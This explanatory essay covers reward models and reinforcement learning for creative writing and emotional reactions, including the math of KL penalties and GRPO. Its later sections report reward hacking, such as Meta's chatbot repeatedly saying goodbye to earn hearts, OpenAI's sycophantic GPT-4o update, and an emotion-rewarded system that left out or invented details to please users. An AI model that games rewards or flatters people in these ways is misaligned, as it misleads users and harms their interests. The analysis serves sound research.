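The models in these results were not trained for the test. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for creative writing on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum, counting the story with more upvotes in each pair as the preferred one. On 2,480 newer pairs, the best scalar model agreed with the votes 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without this training.

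A scalar reward model can therefore learn something about taste from enough suitable examples, but it will also learn whatever else predicts upvotes. To limit this, the team paired stories so that the winner was always the later one, which had less time to collect votes, and balanced the pairs by length. Without the length balancing, a small reward model reached only 70% and chose the longer story in most pairs. Upvotes also record how many people liked a story, but not how much they liked it.

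A policy needs a reward model that can judge machine-written texts, and the results on those texts were weaker. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write stories for 40 prompts, ranked the stories with their reward model and showed readers the top-ranked and bottom-ranked story for each prompt. Readers preferred the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41%, although these should have been the easiest pairs for the model to rank correctly.

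Preferences about machine-written and human-written stories can also differ systematically. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the best of four stories. GPT-4o did best among existing models, at 66.3%, while several scalar reward models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Existing models did markedly worse when a person had written the preferred story and language models had written the others.

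Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward models on about 100,000 pairs. One scored 75.0%, but another, trained on the same pairs from a different starting model, scored only 61.4%. Language models had ranked most of the test stories before people checked the rankings, so the test may be biased towards stories that language models rank highly.

### Whether reasoning helps

Training a LitBench reward model to reason before giving a verdict lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on 500 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had judged. Its reasoning model agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a scalar model built from the same 32-billion-parameter language model.

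The difference may come from how the models learned to reason. Fein and colleagues trained theirs to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1. The storytelling model also began by imitating a stronger model, which brought it to 63.1%, but a second training stage then rewarded it for correct verdicts.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a 4-billion-parameter judge. The judge scored 60.0% before training, 64.7% after imitating a larger model's reasoning and 83.2% after training that rewarded correct verdicts. A language model trained on the LitBench votes produced the labels in this test, so the percentages can't be compared with rates of agreement between a model and people.

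The scalar storytelling model may also have had too few human-labelled examples. The screenwriters labelled just over 4,000 pairs for training, a tenth of the number in LitBench, and language models supplied further labels.

### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Raychev and colleagues then trained policies with their judges. The judges that reasoned were more accurate on fixed pairs of human-written stories, but in seven of eight settings the judges that answered directly produced the policy with the better peak performance. An earlier version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

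The team suspects that the learned reasoning becomes unreliable as the policy's stories drift from the human-written ones, but didn't test this. The language model that supplied the labels also judged which policies were better. A different language model compared 80 pairs of outputs and preferred the policies with direct judges in 42, which is not a clear difference.

Repetitive outputs could also get high ratings. In one run with a direct judge, 94% of the outputs began with the same line when the policy's rating was at its highest. A reader may like that line the first time, but a test that compares two stories at a time can't measure how a reader would feel about seeing it every time.

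### How the KL penalty turns a gap into odds

Suppose now that the reward model is perfect. What the policy does with the rewards still depends on the KL penalty. For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes text y, and π(y) the probability after training. Training tries to maximise

sum of π(y) × r(y) − β × KL(π, π₀),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. The best policy is

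π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting that into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so the objective is largest when π equals π*.

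If two texts were equally likely before training, the best policy favors the one with the higher reward by odds of e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. Among the three eulogies, C's Bradley–Terry reward is 0.47 higher than B's. The odds that the best policy writes C rather than B are therefore 1.6 to 1 at β = 1 and about 110 to 1 at β = 0.1.

With Bradley–Terry rewards and β = 1, the policy's output reproduces the disagreement among the raters. The reward model predicts that raters choose C over B 61.5% of the time, and when the policy writes one of the two, it writes C 61.5% of the time, which is odds of 1.6 to 1. At β = 0.1, C's share rises to 99.1%, so the readers who preferred B almost never get it.

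Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change the policy, because Z is multiplied by the same factor as every other term. The policy therefore doesn't use the overall level of a reaction. Even if every eulogy the model can write for the bus driver leaves readers cold, the policy favors the best one as strongly as it would if all the eulogies moved readers to tears and the best one led by the same margin.

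Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. So at a fixed β, a normalisation method that spreads the rewards more widely makes training favour high-reward texts more strongly. In the next table, the policy can write only the three eulogies, which were equally likely before training.

| Method | Winner | Lead over second place | Winner's probability at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
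| Raw mean | A | 14 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Z-score | B | 0.44 | 46% | 99% |
| Min–max | B | 0.20 | 39% | 83% |
| Bradley–Terry | C | 0.47 | 50% | 99% |

Z-scores and min–max both choose B, but at β = 0.1 a policy trained on min–max scores would still write another eulogy 17% of the time. With raw means on the 100-point scale, β would have to be about 30 to reduce A's odds over B to 1.6 to 1. A developer who changes the normalisation without adjusting β therefore also changes how strongly the policy favours the higher-scoring text.

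Real training rarely reaches this optimum, but β still has a large effect. Raychev and colleagues trained policies with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which replaces r(y) in the Bradley–Terry loss with β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) to train the policy on choices without a separate numerical reward. As they lowered β from 0.1 to 0.002, the policy's peak rating rose from 357 to 1,122 on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison. The judge and the evaluator learned from related labels and may make the same mistakes, so the higher rating doesn't show that people would like the stories more.

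Like the plain Bradley–Terry loss, the DPO loss ignores how much better the winner of each pair was.

### Dividing by the spread within a prompt

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common training algorithm, adds a normalisation of its own. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of texts and the reward model scores them. In the version that *Rewarding Creativity* sets out, each text then gets an *advantage*,

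advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Because texts are compared within a group, the developer doesn't need to train another model to predict the expected reward.

If four eulogies for the bus driver get rewards of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Four eulogies for his colleague that get 0, 10, 20 and 30 have the same advantages. Both groups therefore push the policy equally hard, even though the first four may differ only by a comma and readers' reactions to the second four range from boredom to tears. Z-scores gave the unmoved reader's one-point preference too much influence in the same way, except that they divide by each reader's standard deviation, and here the division is by each prompt's.

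Dividing the reward by its spread s has roughly the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by s. This is only approximate because s changes as the policy does. When the texts for a prompt hardly differ in reward, the effective β is very small, so the penalty barely restrains the policy. The differences on such prompts may also be mostly errors of the reward model, which the division enlarges along with any real differences.

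Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO, giving one point for each correct verdict and a bonus point for correct verdicts if the judge was mostly right whichever story came first. Within any group, either all correct verdicts got the bonus or none did, so the rewards were 0 and 1 in some groups and 0 and 2 in others. The bonus had practically no effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which removes this difference. If half the verdicts in a group are correct, the advantages are −1 and +1 in both cases.

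The same would happen to a developer who doubled all rewards for eulogies because readers care more about eulogies than about jokes.

Dividing by the spread of a prompt's rewards can still be useful. The scale of a reward model's output can differ between prompts for reasons unrelated to readers, and without the division a few prompts with widely spread rewards could dominate training. But when the reward is based on emotional impact, the spread is part of what the developer wanted to measure.

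The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean and leave out the division. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *EnGRICH* when training reward models that write critiques. *Rewarding Creativity* also subtracts only the mean when training its reward model, although the formula it gives includes the division. The eulogies for the driver would then get advantages between −0.015 and +0.015, and those for his colleague between −15 and +15.

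Neither version can learn from a group in which every text gets the same reward, because every advantage is then zero, even if the texts were all superb or all terrible. *EnGRICH* addresses the case where every critique in a group gives the wrong verdict. The model revises one critique using hints about what it missed, and if the new verdict is right, the rewards in the group differ and the model can learn from them.

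Some information may be lost before GRPO starts. The reasoning model in *Rewarding Creativity* can only compare two stories, so the team picks one story from each group at random as a reference. The others get +1 if the model prefers them to the reference and −1 if it doesn't. A story that is barely better than the reference and one that is far better both get +1. If the reference is the weakest story in the group, all the others get +1, and the differences in quality between them don't affect training.

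### Curved transformations of the reward

Developers often want several things at once, such as a eulogy that is moving and also gets the man's life right. If they add up a reward for each, a high score on one can make up for a terrible score on the other. To prevent this, they can put each reward through a curve before adding. One such curve is

log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reward of a reference text. With Bradley–Terry rewards, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a rater prefers the text to the reference. Adding the logarithms then gives the logarithm of the probability that the text beats the reference on every count, if the judgments are independent.

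Suppose one eulogy scores 5 above the reference for how moving it is and 3 below it for accuracy, while another scores 0.5 above on both. Adding these differences gives 2 and 1, so the moving but inaccurate eulogy ranks higher. Transforming each difference before adding gives −3.06 and −0.95, so the second eulogy ranks higher.

The curve is steep for low rewards and nearly flat for high ones. Raising a reward from −3 to −1 adds 1.74 to the total, but raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 0.04. Training therefore pushes the policy only weakly toward extreme rewards, which is useful because a reward model is often least reliable there. However, a text that overwhelms readers also adds hardly more to the total than one they clearly prefer to the reference.

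Even with a single reward, the transformation changes the best policy. At β = 1, a text that scores 5 points above an equally likely reference would end up 148 times as likely as the reference if the reward were not transformed, but only twice as likely with the transformation. The order of the texts stays the same, so a benchmark that checks only which text scores higher would rate both reward models the same.

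The ranking of texts also depends on whether the developer applies a curve before or after combining readers' scores. Adding the logarithms of the scores gives the same order as multiplying the scores, which favours texts that nobody dislikes. Taking the logarithm of the average score leaves the order of the averages unchanged.

A condition, like a curve, can limit how much a reaction adds to the reward. *EnGRICH* gives extra reward for a good critique only if the verdict is correct, so that the model isn't rewarded for plausible critiques that support wrong verdicts. Likewise, a developer could reward a eulogy for being moving only if its facts are right.

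### One score for a whole text

Suppose one sentence in a 400-word eulogy for a driver, about how the driver always waited for late passengers, makes a reader cry. The reader gives the eulogy a score of 90. GRPO assigns the resulting advantage to every token, so training makes the opening greeting and the list of hobbies more likely, along with the sentence that made the reader cry.

Over many texts, such errors can cancel out. If half of the policy's eulogies include the sentence and half, independently, include a list of hobbies, the list has no advantage on average. But in a group of four where two texts have the sentence, the list will appear in those two and no others one time in sixteen, and it will get just as much credit as the sentence. A detail about one man may not appear often enough for averaging to correct this. If the policy always writes the sentence and the list together,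 more ratings can't separate their effects.

Length also affects how much credit each token gets. The GRPO formula in *Rewarding Creativity* divides each text's contribution by its number of tokens. With equal advantages, each token in a 100-token eulogy gets four times the weight of each token in a 400-token one. If those advantages are negative because the texts scored badly, each token in the longer eulogy gets a smaller penalty.

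Readers could instead give a score after each paragraph. In the earlier example, one eulogy produced feelings of intensity 2, 9, 4 and 1 over its four paragraphs, and another produced 3, 4, 5 and 6. One option is to credit each paragraph with the change it causes. If readers start at 0, the first eulogy's paragraphs get +2, +7, −5 and −3, and the second's get +3, +1, +1 and +1. These changes always add up to the final intensity, here 1 and 6, so a policy that maximises the total learns to write strong endings, whatever happens before them. Crediting only rises above the previous peak gives totals of 9 and 6, which rewards the strongest moment instead.

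Collecting such scores takes more of readers' time, so a developer would want a model to predict them. *LitArc-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models can do this, using 430 questionnaires from 81 readers of 39 Chinese literary excerpts. A model can seem to follow readers' feelings just by using a passage's position in the text or counting emotional words. The models' predictions of changes between neighbouring passages remained useful after the researchers allowed for both, but the predicted numbers were less dependable. For now, a developer could trust a prediction that feeling rises at a certain paragraph more than a prediction of how much it rises.

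Scores for each paragraph still don't show what caused a reaction. Readers may cry at the second paragraph because they learned in the first that the driver's daughter was once the late passenger. Training algorithms can partly allow for this by crediting each paragraph with all the rewards that come after it, but then the first paragraph also gets credit for effects it didn't cause. To find out how much the first paragraph contributed, the developer would have to remove it and show the rest to new readers, who might well differ from the original ones.

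## What models trained on reactions learned

Users of Meta's chatbot can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into a reward, used it to train its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and tested the trained model on the chatbot's users.

### From hearts to a reward

A message with a heart counts as 1 and every other message as 0. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the team oversampled those messages until they made up 10% of a million training examples. Each example contains up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer and the 0 or 1. A reward model with 8 billion parameters learned to output P, the probability of a heart, by reducing

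loss = −log P for an answer with a heart, and

loss = −log(1 − P) for an answer without one.

When the predicted probability of a heart, P, is 0.2, the loss is 1.61 if the user gave a heart and 0.22 if not. Oversampling makes the outputs too high because it multiplies the odds of a heart by 111, from 1:999 to 1:9. An output of 50% therefore corresponds to a chance of about 0.9% in real use. Oversampling doesn't change the ranking of the answers.

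This loss uses one answer at a time, while the Bradley–Terry loss compares two answers to the same request. To see how much that matters, the team took a public dataset of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at ranking new pairs than one trained on the full pairs. But annotators had judged every answer in that dataset, whereas most of Meta's zeros come from users who expressed no judgment.

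On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model scored a random answer with a heart above a random answer without one 85% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the model would work for training a policy, which requires distinguishing between two answers to the same request. If one answer comforts a lonely user and the other corrects a spreadsheet formula, the model can predict which got the heart from the kind of conversation alone.

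A more convincing test used ten versions of the chatbot. For each version, the team averaged the predicted scores on the same 10,000 prompts and compared that average with the change in hearts when real users tried the version. The correlation was 0.95. However, the team had not trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts, so none had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### More hearts, at a price

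To train the policy, the team combined three reward models. Two learned helpfulness and safety from expert annotators' comparisons, and the third predicted hearts. Each had its own set of prompts. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt and was then updated on the best-scoring one, with a KL penalty to limit how much it changed. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts.

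Meta then assigned users at random to one of the three resulting models, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

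These rates amount to about 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 hearts per million prompts. The larger increase is far too big to be chance. The smaller one is less certain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. The true interval is probably wider and may include zero, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many prompts and give many hearts.

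Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the helpfulness model uses the Bradley–Terry loss, which makes the zero point of its scores arbitrary. The differences in score are more informative. A drop of 0.25 means an annotator would prefer the original model's answer to the most heart-driven model's about 56% of the time, and a drop of 0.07 means about 52%.

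Helpfulness fell even though its weight never changed. Adding a weight of 0.3 for hearts raised the total to 1.3, which cut helpfulness's share from 70% to 54%. Safety conflicts with hearts more directly, since people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a proper one. Filtering such cases out of the training data hardly helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to counteract the problem.

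The most visible change was in the chatbot's tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The length of its answers changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, although users do give hearts to facts they believe are right. The team concluded that the reward model was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

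### Who gives a heart, and what silence means

The chance that a message gets a heart is the product of two others:

chance of a heart = chance that the user likes it × chance that a user who likes it presses the heart.

If users who like a message were equally likely to press the heart whatever the message, hearts would rank messages by how many users like them. But users often press the heart to end a conversation on a warm note. Suppose 40% of users like a farewell and one in 100 of those presses the heart, while 80% like an explanation of a tax form and one in 1,000 of those does. The farewell then gets five times as many hearts per message, though only half as many users like it.

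A user who doesn't press the heart may have disliked the answer. But they may also have copied a recipe and gone to cook, not know that the button exists, or be crying over a eulogy they asked for. All of these cases are labeled 0 in training, the same as an answer that made a user angry.

Some users also react much more than others. Suppose everyone sends the same number of messages, but 1% of users give a heart to one answer in 20 and the rest to one in 2,000. The overall rate is then about 0.1%, as at Meta, and half of all hearts come from that 1% of users. A developer could limit how many hearts each user contributes, but that would not help with the users who never give any.

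### Goodbyes that earn hearts

In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. A user who gives a heart to the last message may be grateful for the whole conversation, but the heart is recorded only for the farewell. The policy learned to say goodbye more often. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as before.

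At a weight of 0.3, this became reward hacking. When a user typed gibberish, the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn. The team saw no hacking at a weight of 0.1, but one example from that version is doubtful, because the chatbot answers a greeting by saying it was nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day.

The reward model's predictions of hearts were roughly right here. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two versions, and both figures are within the margin of error of the increases in hearts from live users. The problem was treating hearts as a measure of satisfaction, so a better predictor of hearts would not have fixed it.

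The team suggests counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle. They left this for future work and instead limited misplaced goodbyes by giving hearts a lower weight.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had a more public failure with user ratings. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. This behaviour is *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

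The update included a new reward based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that users give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI initially thought that the update's changes, including this reward, better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but may have caused the sycophancy in combination. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

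Adding a second reward can lead a model to favor flattery even if the main reward stays the same. Suppose the main reward is 2 for a candid answer and 1 for a flattering one, while the reward from thumbs ratings is 0 for the candid answer and 3 for the flattering one. If the developer adds the thumbs reward with weight w, the totals are 2 and 1 + 3w, so the flattering answer scores higher when w is greater than one third.

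*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article on the withdrawal, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off" before its release, but that OpenAI went ahead because a trial with users had gone well. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of reaction that the new reward used, so a model that has learned to please users in the moment should do well in them. The testers' informal impressions, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks" in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), are meant to catch problems that such trials miss, as they did in this case.

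OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own mistake. OpenAI released several changes together, so it's unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Meta's experiment is better evidence of what a reward from reactions does, because its three versions differed only in the weight on heart reactions. But Meta mainly examined tone and farewells, and a chatbot can be cheerful without agreeing with users who are wrong.

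### Why train on users' reactions at all

Annotators follow researchers' guidelines and judge answers to questions they didn't ask. A paid annotator can check whether the driver's eulogy is well organised and polite, but no guideline could tell the annotator whether it sounds like him. His daughter knows, and if she presses the heart, she records information that the usual data lacks.

Meta's results partly support this argument. Although expert annotators had already shaped the baseline model, users could still come to like it more, particularly in conversations about relationships. The model lost little helpfulness when hearts had the lower weight. Developers also get many reactions without paying for them, and can test on real behaviour whether a change in training had the intended effect.

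Paid ratings have similar weaknesses, so it would be unfair to compare users' reactions with the ratings of an ideal annotator. The raters in OpenAI's 2019 summarisation experiment rewarded copying from the source text, apparently because they were in a hurry.

A developer could also use reactions only to check new models. Han and colleagues recommend blocking a release if its predicted rate of hearts falls, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. This is less risky than training on the prediction, because the policy isn't optimized to exploit the prediction's errors. But a developer who tries 50 versions and always keeps the highest-scoring one is also selecting for errors that raise the score.

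### A simulated user with an emotion score

Simulated users react to every message, while real users may not. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, used simulated users to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to give emotional support.

A language model plays each user. It receives a character with a personality, a personal problem and a hidden intention, such as wanting sincere praise for something the character did. After each reply from the policy, it goes through the following steps:

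1. It works out what the reply is trying to express.
2. It judges whether the reply fits the character's hidden intention.
3. It writes down the character's thoughts and feelings about the reply.
4. It changes the character's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by between −10 and +10 points.
5. It writes the character's answer in a mood that fits the new score.

The final emotion score divided by 100 is the reward for the whole conversation. If the score drops to zero, the conversation ends early.

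Training used 500 such scenarios, and the test used 100 others. The table compares results from the training algorithm that produced the best model with those of a much larger commercial model. Some versions of the policy had to write out their reasoning before each reply.

| Model | Emotional support | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| After training, direct replies | 61.7 | 53.4 |
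| After training, reasoning first | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 83.3 |

Before training, 76% of the support conversations ended with an emotion score below 10. After training, the figure was 9% for the version that reasons before replying. Training slightly lowered that version's scores on a mathematics test (from 77.8 to 76.6) and for following instructions (from 70.4 to 68.6), and slightly raised its programming score.

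The trained models praised users more, named feelings that users had only hinted at, and rarely gave advice. Models that replied directly tended to settle on stock phrases such as "I'm here for you", which the team says show no understanding of a particular person's situation.

### What "verifiable" means for an emotion

RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. "Verifiable" comes from training on mathematics and code, where a program can check whether an answer is right. "Traceable" would be more accurate for RLVER's rewards. Anybody can read the simulator's reasoning and see how it arrived at +7, but the number can't be checked because there is no person whose mood rose by 7 points.

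The hidden intentions also determine what counts as a good reply. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the character believes they did nothing wrong and wants the policy to agree. Agreeing should raise the emotion score, whether or not the character was at fault. These scenarios reward something close to the behaviour that led OpenAI to withdraw its update. Other characters want criticism or help reflecting on their own part in the events, so the policy learns to work out what each user wants to hear instead of agreeing with everyone.

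By default, the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in training and in the test. The test scenarios were new, but responses that suit a peculiarity in how this model simulates emotions would raise the score in both. For example, if its simulated users react to praise more warmly than people do, the policy will learn to praise too much and score higher on the test as a result.

The team also built a stricter version of the simulator, whose characters reveal less about themselves and respond only to replies that address what they want. The best model scored 59.6 against it, compared with 79.2 against the ordinary version. A model trained with the stricter version did worse against both, scoring 44.7 against the stricter one and 66.4 against the ordinary one. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that a user who is hard to please gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from.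 The score of 59.6 shows that the best model didn't depend entirely on a lenient simulator, although DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both versions.

The team also had a language model grade five skills, such as depth of empathy, and every trained model beat the original on all five. These results come from simulated users and automatic judges, so we can't tell from them whether real people would feel better. Wang, Ma and colleagues point out that the simulator's scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships, but that finding comes from earlier work, before anyone had trained a model to raise the scores. As with Meta's ten versions, a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on the measure.

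### Rewarding an improvement in mood

A simulated user's mood and interests can conflict. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured both in a system that helps people find and book things. After each reply, a simulated user labels its emotion with one of seven words, such as "satisfied" or "abusive". A positive emotion counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1.

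A reply's reward depends on how it compares with other replies the policy writes at the same point in the conversation. The team normalises the replies' emotion values within this group, as in GRPO. A reply that satisfies the user therefore earns the same reward whether the other replies all left the user neutral or all made the user abusive.

The team started with a model trained to imitate human operators, then added a reward for emotion, for completing the task, or for both.

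| Reward added | Tasks completed | Average emotion (−1 to 1) | Missing or invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Emotion | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Task completion | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

The system trained only on the emotion reward made simulated users happiest but completed the fewest tasks. It could please them with answers that left out or invented details. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a good immediate reaction coming with a worse outcome for the user.

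The conflict doesn't always occur. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with another language model, the emotion reward raised task completion from 47.5% to 49.8%, although missing or invented details still became more common. They conclude that an emotion reward alone doesn't reliably improve task completion.

The team also tested the system trained on both rewards with paid participants completing assigned tasks. Participants rated their feelings after the conversation at 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for a version without emotion labels or reinforcement learning. Each system received fewer than 100 ratings, and the team reports that the new one differed significantly only from an older system, which scored 3.86. The new system asked for clarification in 73% of conversations, compared with 53%, which is probably useful to someone making a booking. It also ended 22% of conversations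 warmly, compared with 10%.

These participants didn't need the bookings, so a mistake had no consequences for them. The test didn't include the version trained only on emotion, which would have been the most interesting one to try on people.

### Brain signals and Reddit replies

People could also react without pressing or saying anything. Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, used existing recordings of electrical brain activity (EEG) made while 12 people read roughly 400 sentences from film reviews. They trained a model to score sentences from the text and the brain signals, then used its scores to train GPT-2 to write reviews.

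The scoring model put 82.9% of sentence pairs in the right order when it had both the text and brain signals, compared with 79.3% when it had only the text. Replacing the brain signals with random noise lowered the figure to 75.4%. Harada and Oseki infer that the signals contain useful information. However, most of the accuracy comes from the text, and the noise may simply have confused the model. Signals recorded while the same people read other sentences would have been a fairer control.

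Harada and Oseki based the "right order" on sentiment labels from an existing dataset, counting a positive sentence as better than a neutral or negative one. The order doesn't reflect what the 12 readers preferred, because they had tried to work out the sentiment of each sentence and never compared two. If a reader enjoyed a negative review more than a positive one, the positive one would still be labeled as preferred in the training data.

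The trained model wrote reviews that GPT-4o and an automatic classifier rated as more positive. It was also positive where that made little sense. Given the opening of a review that asked whether anyone really needed a 77-minute film on its subject, it answered "Absolutely!" and praised the film. The experiment is weak evidence that brain signals can replace ratings, but good evidence that a policy learns whatever definition of preference its data contains, regardless of the signal's source.

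Replies on social media are much easier to collect. Scott and Roberts (2026), in *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback*, trained a reward model on Reddit conversations to predict how effective a reply would be in its context. Policies trained with it scored higher for humour and engagement and reasoned about as well as before. Their toxicity and bias also shifted in ways that matched the Reddit training data.

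### Approval now and benefit later

Meta chose hearts partly because users who give them are more likely to come back. Han and colleagues compared people's reactions on their first day with the chatbot to whether they were still active between 8 and 14 days later. They controlled for how many messages each person sent on the first day and how often they generated images. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down.

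This effect is small. If someone has a 50% chance of returning, 8% higher odds raise it to 51.9%. If the share means hearts per message, an increase of 10 percentage points is also very large, since users give hearts to only 0.1% of messages overall. Meta's strongest training raised that rate by 0.028 percentage points. At the same ratio, that would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%, which would be very hard to detect.

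The link may not be causal either. People who like the chatbot probably give more hearts and also come back more often, so a chatbot that gets extra hearts by saying goodbye warmly may not bring more people back. Meta's live test could have been used to check this, because users were assigned to the three versions at random, but Han and colleagues report only the effect on hearts. They list retention and trust as signals to explore later, and warn that long-term outcomes are harder to predict from individual answers.

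Even a clear effect on retention wouldn't show that users were better off. Someone may return every night because the chatbot has replaced their friends, or stop using it because it solved their problem. Georgetown Law wrote its brief in response to a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling". Such cases show why it matters how users fare later, but not how often users' approval conflicts with their welfare.

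Measuring that would take a longer experiment. A developer could randomly assign users to either a model trained on reactions or one that wasn't, and ask both groups a month later how they are sleeping, whether they see their friends and whether they regret any advice they followed. The developer would also have to ask people who stopped using the chatbot, since those it served worst may be the first to leave.
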